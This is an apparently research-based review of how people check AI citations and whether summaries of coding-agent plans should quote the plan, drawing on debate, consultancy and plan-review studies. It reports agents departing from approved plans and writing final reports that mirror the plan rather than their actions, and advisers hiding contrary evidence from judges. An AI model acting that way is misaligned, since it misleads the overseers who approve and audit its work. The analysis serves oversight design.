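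Liu, Zhang and Liang suggest that copying explains this. Bing Chat's sentences were the closest to the wording of the pages they cited. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution, which it cited accurately but which didn't answer the question.

The later results from Worledge and colleagues show that rewording doesn't have to make citations irrelevant. GPT-4 started from passages it had already selected, so its reworded answers had high precision, although full support still fell.

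Newer systems still cite sources that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested agents that search the web and write research reports. Between 39 and 77 percent of their cited claims passed a fact check, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, while OpenAI's models gave the most citations and scored between 39 and 59 percent. The paper suggests models are more likely to mix up facts when they combine more passages, though models from different companies also differ in other ways.

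### Shorter evidence

Later studies found that people check a claim faster against a short passage than a long one. In the tests for *Attribute First, then Generate*, citing short passages instead of whole documents cut the average checking time from 47 to 22 seconds for news summaries and from 59 to 35 seconds for answers to questions.

A passage can be too short, however. When the evidence shrank from whole documents to selected passages, the share of summary sentences with full support fell from 89 to 80 percent. The missing detail was often in the rest of the source sentence or in the next one. But for answers to questions, the share with full support rose from 88 to 94 percent.

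*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes a system for summarizing several news articles at once. A language model breaks each article into single claims and copies a verbatim quotation for each. Software finds the quotation in the article, and the model then writes a summary from selected claims. Every sentence in the summary links back to the quotations, so it is effectively a quote-backed summary, though the paper doesn't use that term.

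Three annotators judged 255 claims from each of three systems. They took 31 seconds per claim when the evidence was a long passage, 14 seconds when it was part of a sentence, and 9 seconds when it was a quotation for that claim alone. Guan points out that these quotations were also the shortest, so length alone may explain the drop from 14 to 9 seconds. Annotators also found full support for 68, 82 and 89 percent of the claims respectively, and well-supported claims may be quicker to confirm.

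Short citations save the reader less time when there are too many of them. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) reports that models forced to cite individual sentences sometimes cited about nine per statement, and only 30 to 39 percent of those were relevant. The paper did not measure how long people took to check such statements, but a reader would have to look up nine sentences, most of them irrelevant.

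### Catching wrong answers

Faster checking is only useful if people still notice errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) had 162 people judge AI-generated answers about three science articles, and 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation.

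*PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that highlights the evidence for an answer on the web page itself. Ninety-two students checked answers and completed tasks with and without the highlights. *HoT* (2025) instead tested highlights in the model's own text. The model restated the question and highlighted the key facts both there and in its answer. Sixty-three students judged answers to arithmetic and reading questions, either with or without the highlights.

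| Study | Evidence | Seconds per check | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | Full article | 46 | about 74% |
| | Three paragraphs | 33 | about 81% |
| | AI explanation | 25 | about 41% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | No highlights | 73 | 60% |
| | Highlights on the web page | 67 | 70% |
| *HoT* | No highlights | 62 | 72% |
| | Highlights in the answer | 47 | 55% |

The percentages for Irons and colleagues are estimates from two numbers that they report: how often people judged correctly (accuracy) and how often they accepted an answer (acceptance). Accepting a correct answer adds equally to both, so the difference depends only on the wrong answers:

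> share of wrong answers caught = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / (2 × 0.3)

With AI explanations, accuracy was 80.8 percent and acceptance 86.5 percent, which gives 0.5 − 0.057/0.6 ≈ 0.41.

The three studies disagree about whether extra help makes people better at catching errors, possibly because the help came from different sources. Paragraphs from the article and highlights on the web page show the reader the original text, whereas an AI explanation, or a highlight that a model adds to its own answer, can make a wrong answer look well supported. This is only a plausible reading, because the studies differ in many other ways. The AI explanations were also at an unusual disadvantage because the researchers had asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones.

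By the same kind of estimate, people also wrongly rejected about 16 percent of the correct answers when they saw only three paragraphs, compared with 9 percent when they had the full article. They may have rejected answers that the paragraphs didn't contain enough information to confirm.

The browser study shows a more convincing gain in accuracy than in speed. When the evidence was text rather than an image or a map, checking took 70 seconds with or without highlights. The overall times of 73 and 67 seconds are lower than the averages that Nguyen and colleagues give for both types of task, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or measured differently.

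None of the three studies compared quotations with paraphrases. Worledge and colleagues did, but they measured how long people took to check a sentence, not how many errors they missed. It is therefore unknown whether people catch more errors in quoted text or only check it faster.

Readers may also not use the evidence. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers edited AI-generated text with an interface that matched each claim to evidence from the source papers. They trusted the text less than they did with ordinary citations but edited it in much the same way. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface kept them from using the evidence fully. By contrast, the annotators in the timing studies had to check every sentence.

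### Longer documents

Most of these experiments used short answers to specific questions. In the study by Worledge and colleagues, the snippets behind an answer averaged 236 words, so the quoted answers were about a quarter as long and the entailed ones about a seventh. News summaries are often much more compressed, and a longer source contains more premises that a quoted text would have to list.

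The checker also knows from the question what matters. Any reader can see that the quoted answer about the two films lacks a "yes" or "no". A summary has no such question to check it against, so an omission is harder to notice. Irons and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who worked from excerpts were faster than those who searched the full text, but missed more of the key information. Much of the time saved by quotations also comes from not reading the rest of the source.

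## What would it achieve to require plan summaries to quote the plan?

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have a plan mode, in which the agent explores the code, writes a plan for the change and waits for the user to approve it before editing anything. Users of Magentic-UI, a similar system, can edit the agent's plan and have to accept it before the work starts (*Magentic-UI*, 2025). If a plan is too long or too technical for the person approving it, they need a summary, which an AI system will usually write.

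A quotation rule would require the summary to contain passages copied from the plan, and software would reject any quotation that didn't match. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule on plans, and no product appears to require it. The nearest existing tools check the reports that agents write after finishing a task. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) lists several that link claims in such a report to records of what the agent did. The effects of a quotation rule therefore have to be inferred from studies of how people review plans and from experiments in which people judged a text mainly from quotations.

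### How people review agents' plans

For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans they get from coding agents. Six described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or accepting them with little review. One read at most a page before accepting a plan. Another spent less than five minutes reading but then inspected the resulting code line by line. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the changes or expected to check the result later. That reasoning doesn't work for a step nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

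Approval rates are weak evidence of how carefully people read. Felder and colleagues cite HULA, a system in which engineers must approve a plan before the agent writes code. The engineers approved 82 percent of the plans, which could mean that the plans were good or were read lightly. Habits also change with experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than other users, but also interrupted the agent more often.

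Felder and colleagues built a tool that lists a plan's assumptions and decisions as separate items, which the developer can challenge or edit. Sixteen developers tried it along with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. With the new tool, a larger share of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it. They also felt more in control and took longer. The researchers compared the developers' changes, ratings and review times, which don't show whether the developers caught more of the mistakes in a plan.

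Feeling in control of an AI agent is a poor guide to whether a person will catch its mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when a display listed an agent's steps with summaries in between. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output sometimes contained a defect that caused no visible failure. They were often highly confident while missing the defect, and some misinterpreted the evidence of it. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study of a plan mode for spreadsheets, found that its 24 users had a higher opinion of working with the AI, but this measures their experience rather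 than their accuracy.

To test the quotation rule, researchers would have to plant errors in plans and count how many the reviewers catch, because reviewers might well feel reassured by seeing the plan's own words even if they caught no more errors than before.

### Judging a story from verified quotations

Some experiments on supervising AI systems come close to this situation. A judge chooses between two answers to a question about a story. The judge can't read the story, or has little time to do so, but sees short passages copied from it. In consultancy, one adviser who has read the story argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers.

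In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. For some questions the workers had only the story, and for others they also had one to three passages that a writer had picked to support each answer, with or without the writers' arguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they then added a round of counter-arguments and used 16 judges who had done well in a pilot test.

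*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) hid the whole story from the judge. The advisers were people, mostly from a university debating team, and software highlighted every verbatim quotation in their arguments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo as the adviser. Software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly, and the researchers told the judges not to trust unverified quotations.

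The table shows how often human judges chose the correct answer. The ranges for the first experiment cover three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers picked the wrong answer.

| Experiment | What the judge had | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Story for 90 seconds | 63–70% |
| | Story and passages | 72–74% |
| | Story, passages and arguments | 68–72% |
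| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Story and passages | 75% |
| | Story, passages, arguments and counter-arguments | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | One adviser, with quotations | 74% |
| | Two opposing advisers, with quotations | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Question only | 60% |
| | One adviser, with quotations | 78% |
| | Two opposing advisers, with quotations | 88% |

The one-round experiment is the clearest evidence that quotations help people. The quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, depending on the group of questions, and cut the median time from 69 to 54 seconds. Adding the arguments lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points. In the two-round experiment, the arguments made no significant difference.

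The crowdworkers chose an answer 2.8 percentage points more often for each additional passage supporting it. Correct answers may have had more good passages to quote, but a long list of quotations could also make a weak case look strong.

Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues isolated the effect of quotations on human judges, because every one who had an adviser also had quotations. Khan and colleagues did isolate it for a language model judge, GPT-4 Turbo, by letting the advisers use only quotations, only arguments, or both. In both debate and consultancy, accuracy was lowest with arguments alone and highest with quotations alone. The advisers' own prose apparently helped the wrong answer more than the right one. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiment because people find that format more natural, and they didn't repeat the comparison with human judges.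 Of the 16 human judges who completed their survey, 81 percent said they relied mostly on quotations.

### Evidence the judge never sees

In the same experiments, quotations did not reliably keep judges from accepting wrong answers. The single adviser in a consultancy quoted an average of 402 characters per round, while the two advisers in a debate together quoted 362, so consultancy judges saw more of the story, but they still did worse. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges accepted the wrong answer 40 percent of the time when the adviser argued for it.

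Missing evidence was the main cause of wrong judgments in consultancy. Michael and colleagues found that in 52 percent of these cases, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the adviser. Khan and colleagues put the figure at 74 percent. Judges could ask for contrary evidence, but if the adviser gave none, they couldn't tell whether none existed or the adviser had left it out.

A plan reviewer is usually in the same position as a consultancy judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this comparison for anyone who has to decide whether to accept a single model's answer. But an ordinary summarizer isn't told to defend a wrong answer half the time, so error rates in plan review are probably lower than the judges' 22 to 26 percent. However, the judges had a specific question and two answers to choose from, so they knew what evidence to look for, while a reviewer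 who doesn't know that a plan has an exception has no reason to ask about it.

Adding an opponent helped the human judges by 10 points in both studies. Later experiments suggest that some of this gain doesn't depend on quotations from a hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had people judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, with no hidden text for the advisers to quote. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate but did not improve after a consultancy (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19 and consultancy did not.

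In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested language models as judges on three tasks where the judge could not see the source text but could see verified passages from it. Judges did better with debate than when they answered without the text, but no better than when they read the text. A person may not have time to read a long plan, but a language model usually does. If a second model checks the plan, it should therefore get the whole plan rather than quotations from it.

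### Quotations compared with AI explanations

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared quotations with other kinds of help in fact-checking. People judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and an AI assistant provided different information to different groups. The main results cover 280 sentences about which the assistant had little confidence:

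| What people saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 69.3% |
| Search results and verbatim quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |

The quotations helped people when the assistant's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong, even though this group never saw the verdict. Search results without quotations brought no significant improvement, which suggests that the improvement came from the selected passages. When the assistant also showed its reasoning and verdicts, accuracy rose to between 84 and 86 percent where it was right, but people did significantly worse than with no help where it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) similarly found that showing people a model's two candidate answers helped when the model was right and brought no meaningful gain when it was wrong.

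Quotations may stop helping once people have practiced. When Jain and colleagues retested the same pool of people after practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the assistant's full output with its confidence made people less accurate. An engineer who reviews plans every day might likewise gain less from a quotation rule than an occasional reviewer.

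The quotations in this study came from websites that the assistant didn't write, and those in the debate experiments came from published fiction. A plan summary would instead quote a text that an AI system wrote, perhaps the same one that wrote the summary.

### Four designs for a plan summary

A quotation rule could take several forms. Take the sentence "Records older than seven years may be deleted" from the database plan:

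- A quotation-only summary shows that sentence and others like it.
- A quote-backed summary states in new words that the plan permits deleting records after seven years, and shows the sentence next to the claim.
- A freely reworded summary makes the same claim but provides only a link to the place in the plan.
- A mixed summary quotes this sentence because a deletion may be irreversible. It also quotes conditions and permissions, and it rewords routine steps with links to the plan.

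The existing evidence suggests how the four would compare, although nobody has tested them side by side on plans:

| Design | Unsupported content | Length | Checking effort | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation only | Least, except where a passage loses its context | Long | Lowest per statement | Weakest for technical plans, and the reader has to draw the conclusions |
| Quote-backed | Possible in every claim, but the evidence is visible | Longest if the reader reads every passage | Moderate | Good |
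| Free rewording with links | Possible in every claim, with the evidence out of sight | Shortest | Highest | Good, but errors are easy to miss |
| Mixed | Mostly confined to routine steps | Moderate | Low for the quoted steps | Good if technical terms come with definitions |

Quote-backed and freely reworded summaries can use identical sentences, but only the quote-backed ones put the evidence on the page. The practitioners who skimmed their plans would be unlikely to follow dozens of links, and researchers who had a tool for matching claims to evidence often didn't use it fully when short of time. A visible quotation makes readers more likely to at least glance at the evidence.

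Readers of a quote-backed summary may also take a quotation as proof of the claim, but even models that quote perfectly often pick a passage that supports only part of what they claim. The mixed design avoids this problem for the critical steps because they have no separate claim to compare with the quotation. Its weakness is that someone or something has to decide which steps are critical. If the summarizer overlooks a condition, it will also fail to recognize that the step needs quoting.

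### Reviewing a 40,000-word plan in 15 minutes

Suppose a plan has 400 steps of 100 words each, or 40,000 words in total, and the reviewer has 15 minutes. At 200 words per minute, an assumed speed for technical text, the reviewer can read 3,000 words, or 7.5 percent of the plan. Reading the whole plan would take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

Suppose also that 40 of the steps are critical because they are irreversible, depend on a condition or give the agent a permission. The comparison needs a few more assumptions:

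- The shortest passage that conveys a step has 15 words for a routine step and 40 words for a critical one.
- A reworded summary needs 20 words for each critical step and 20 words for each group of ten routine steps.
- Following a link and reading a 100-word step takes 40 seconds.

A quotation-only summary that starts with the critical steps uses 40 × 40 = 1,600 words on them. The remaining 1,400 words are enough for 93 routine steps, so the summary leaves out the other 267. Quoting all 400 steps would take 7,000 words and 35 minutes.

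A freely reworded summary covers the whole plan in 40 × 20 + 36 × 20 = 1,520 words, which takes 7.6 minutes to read. In the remaining 7.4 minutes, the reviewer can follow 11 links. A quote-backed summary contains the same 1,520 words of claims, but the reviewer can use the remaining time to read 1,480 words of quotations, enough for 37 of the critical steps.

The mixed summary has 1,600 words of quotations and 720 words about the routine steps. It takes 11.6 minutes to read, which leaves time for five links.

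| Design | Steps covered | Critical steps read in the plan's words | Routine steps read in the plan's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation only | 133 | 40 | 93 |
| Quote-backed | 400 | 37 | 0 |
| Free rewording with links | 400 | 11 | 0 |
| Mixed | 400 | 40 | 5 |

The table assumes that the reviewer uses the links and quotations for critical steps first, except in the mixed design, where the summary already quotes those steps. With these numbers, the quote-backed and mixed designs are nearly equal. A quote-backed summary describes each critical step twice, which adds 800 words but may help a reader who finds the plan's wording difficult.

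The mixed summary covers routine steps only thinly, since each 20-word sentence describes ten of them. If the software wrongly labels two critical steps as routine, the summary will quote only 38 of the 40 critical steps. The other two will be among 362 steps that the reviewer sees only in reworded form. Five links chosen at random would have only a 1.4 percent chance of including a given one of these steps.

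The result also depends on how many steps are critical. The length of the mixed summary is:

> words = 40 × critical steps + 2 × routine steps

With 400 steps in total, the summary fits into 3,000 words only if at most 57 of them are critical. At 100 words per minute, reading even the 40 critical quotations would take 16 minutes. A reviewer who faces more critical steps or reads at that speed would need more time or a plan divided into parts for separate approval. Shortening the quotations to save time could remove the conditions that made the steps critical.

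People can make a good decision after reading a small share of a text. In the debate experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges saw an average of 3.5 percent of the story and were right 84 percent of the time. But those judges had one question to answer, and two opposing debaters had searched the story for the passages that mattered.

### Benefits of a fixed text

The clearest benefit of a quotation rule is that software can enforce it with a simple string match. Checking whether a reworded claim means the same as the plan requires judgment, and language models are still unreliable at some checks of this kind. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model decide whether records of an agent's actions supported 99 claims from its reports. The model accepted 66, but a person who checked the same records agreed with only 29 of those.

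The 99 claims were harder than average because simpler rules had failed to settle them. Even so, a summary full of reworded claims would leave a model or the reviewer to judge many claims like these. If summaries had to quote the plan, software would check the wording, and the reviewer could concentrate on what the step means and whether to allow it.

Quotations also help settle later disputes. Suppose the summary said the agent would "clean up old data", and the agent deleted five-year-old records. The reviewer and the agent's operator could disagree about whether five years counts as old. If the summary had quoted "Records older than seven years may be deleted", the agent would clearly have gone beyond what the reviewer approved. The plan itself would also settle this if someone had saved the approved version, but the reviewer would have approved the limit without seeing it.

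Felder and colleagues point out that a plan has two readers, the person who approves it and the agent that carries it out. A quotation shows the reviewer the same words the agent will use as instructions. A reworded summary may describe a somewhat different plan from the one the agent will follow.

An agent may not follow the plan closely either. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs of programming agents, which found that the agents often departed from the plans they were given. The agent's final report is a poor guide to whether it followed the plan. In 5,851 coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the reports mentioned only about one in eleven of the agent's actions. The more the agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than its actions. Approved quotations are therefore most useful if software compares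 them with the log of the agent's actions.

### Understanding the quoted words

A reviewer may not understand an exact quotation. Suppose the plan says, "Delete inactive accounts with cascading enabled." In a database, cascading means that deleting a record also deletes the records in other tables that depend on it. A reviewer who doesn't know this could approve the loss of years of invoices. The paraphrase "Deleting an inactive account also deletes its invoices" would be much more useful, if the plan or the database's design supports it.

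This is a serious objection to the quotation-only design, since half of the practitioners interviewed had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. A definition next to each technical term would solve part of the problem. The definition is new wording and could be wrong, but it can come from a glossary that a person has checked once and that applies to every plan. A summarizer that explains each step afresh could make a new error each time.

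Defining a plan's terms doesn't explain how its steps combine. A reviewer could understand "cascading" and "inactive accounts" and still miss that another step in the plan counts an account as inactive after only 30 days. The quote-backed design can put both passages under one claim about their combined effect, so a rule that forbids all rewording would probably work worse than one that allows rewording but requires the relevant quotations alongside it.

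Context can also clarify a quotation. In the one-round experiment by Parrish and colleagues, clicking on a passage took the worker to its place in the story, so the benefit of quotations included easy access to the surrounding text. Automatically adding 20 words before and after each of the 40 critical quotations would lengthen the mixed summary from 2,320 to 3,920 words, which would take almost 20 minutes to read. Software could instead show the surrounding text on request, and always show it when a passage contains a word such as "it" or "otherwise" that depends on an earlier sentence.

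### Consequences the plan doesn't state

A summary can't quote a consequence that the plan never mentions. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues about a plan that relied on a connection between two systems. A network restriction made the connection impossible, but only another team's documentation recorded it. Another practitioner said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". A summary of such a plan could quote it exactly and include every important step without warning the reviewer that the plan wouldn't work.

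Similarly, in debates about the stories, Khan and colleagues found that 26 percent of the wrong judgments involved an answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and 14 percent involved one that required large inferences or guesses beyond the text.

Rewording the plan doesn't remove this limitation, because a faithful summary can't include a network restriction that the plan omits. To find such problems, the reviewer needs a separate assessment of the plan that draws on the code, the database and the team's knowledge. Labeling it as a separate document would let the reviewer distinguish what the agent has proposed from what someone else expects to happen.

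### Who chooses the passages

Even when a summary must quote the plan exactly, the summarizer still chooses what the reviewer sees. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) similarly argues that a procedure for debates between AI systems that ensures accurate statements and a correct verdict does not necessarily control what other information the statements convey. The failures in the consultancy experiments suggest that this lack of control matters more for plan summaries than any misquotation a string match could catch.

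The reviewer could choose some passages instead. Random choice works poorly when only a few steps matter. If a summary leaves out one harmful step among 400, opening 11 random steps will find it less than 3 percent of the time. With 20 such steps, the chance of finding at least one is about 44 percent. A reviewer with a specific concern can do much better by searching the plan for it. For example, someone responsible for the customer database could ask to see every step that mentions it. Searching takes the selection away from the summarizer, but it only covers concerns the reviewer already has.

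A second AI system could read the full plan and select passages independently. If each system missed 5 percent of the critical steps and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one critical step in 400. Two copies of the same model would probably miss many of the same steps, so a different model or a different set of instructions would be better. The debate experiments support giving the second system a specific task, such as looking for passages that argue against approval, because the advisers' quotations helped most when each adviser had a reason to find what the other had left out.

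One product already uses a second agent on plans, though not to select quotations. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes an agent that criticizes and improves the plans of Jules, its coding agent, when no person will review them. Google reports a 9.5 percent reduction in task failure rates. This suggests that a second reading catches some faults, but the figure measures whether tasks fail, not whether a person would have made a better decision.

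A second system also gives the reviewer more to read. In the 15-minute example, the mixed summary leaves room for 680 more words, or 17 more critical quotations. The software could merge duplicate selections and begin with the passages that only the second system chose, since those are the most likely omissions from the original summary.

### When the same system writes the plan and the summary

A quoted source is usually independent of the person quoting it. When a journalist quotes a court judgment, the exact words are evidence of what the judge decided, but an AI system that quotes its own plan provides evidence only of what it wrote earlier. If the plan contained a mistaken belief about the database, the summary could repeat it word for word. The string match would succeed, and the reviewer might take the agreement between the two texts as confirmation of the belief.

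The rule still guards against one kind of error, a difference between the plan and the summary. This is worthwhile because summarizers drop conditions and overstate certainty even when the source is clear. But a reviewer shouldn't treat a statement in the plan as evidence that a step is safe. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that some developers treated test results as guarantees that an agent's code was correct. A label such as "verified quotation" could lead reviewers to trust a plan in the same way. Jain and colleagues told their fact-checkers that quotations were guaranteed to come from the web page but might still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. A plan summary could carry a similar warning.

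A better remedy is to quote other sources along with the plan. If the agent writes that a step will delete only test records, the summary can also show the command and the name of the database it will act on. A program can read that name from the system's settings, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's description. If the plan names the test database but the settings point to the live one, the reviewer will see the conflict before approving the step.
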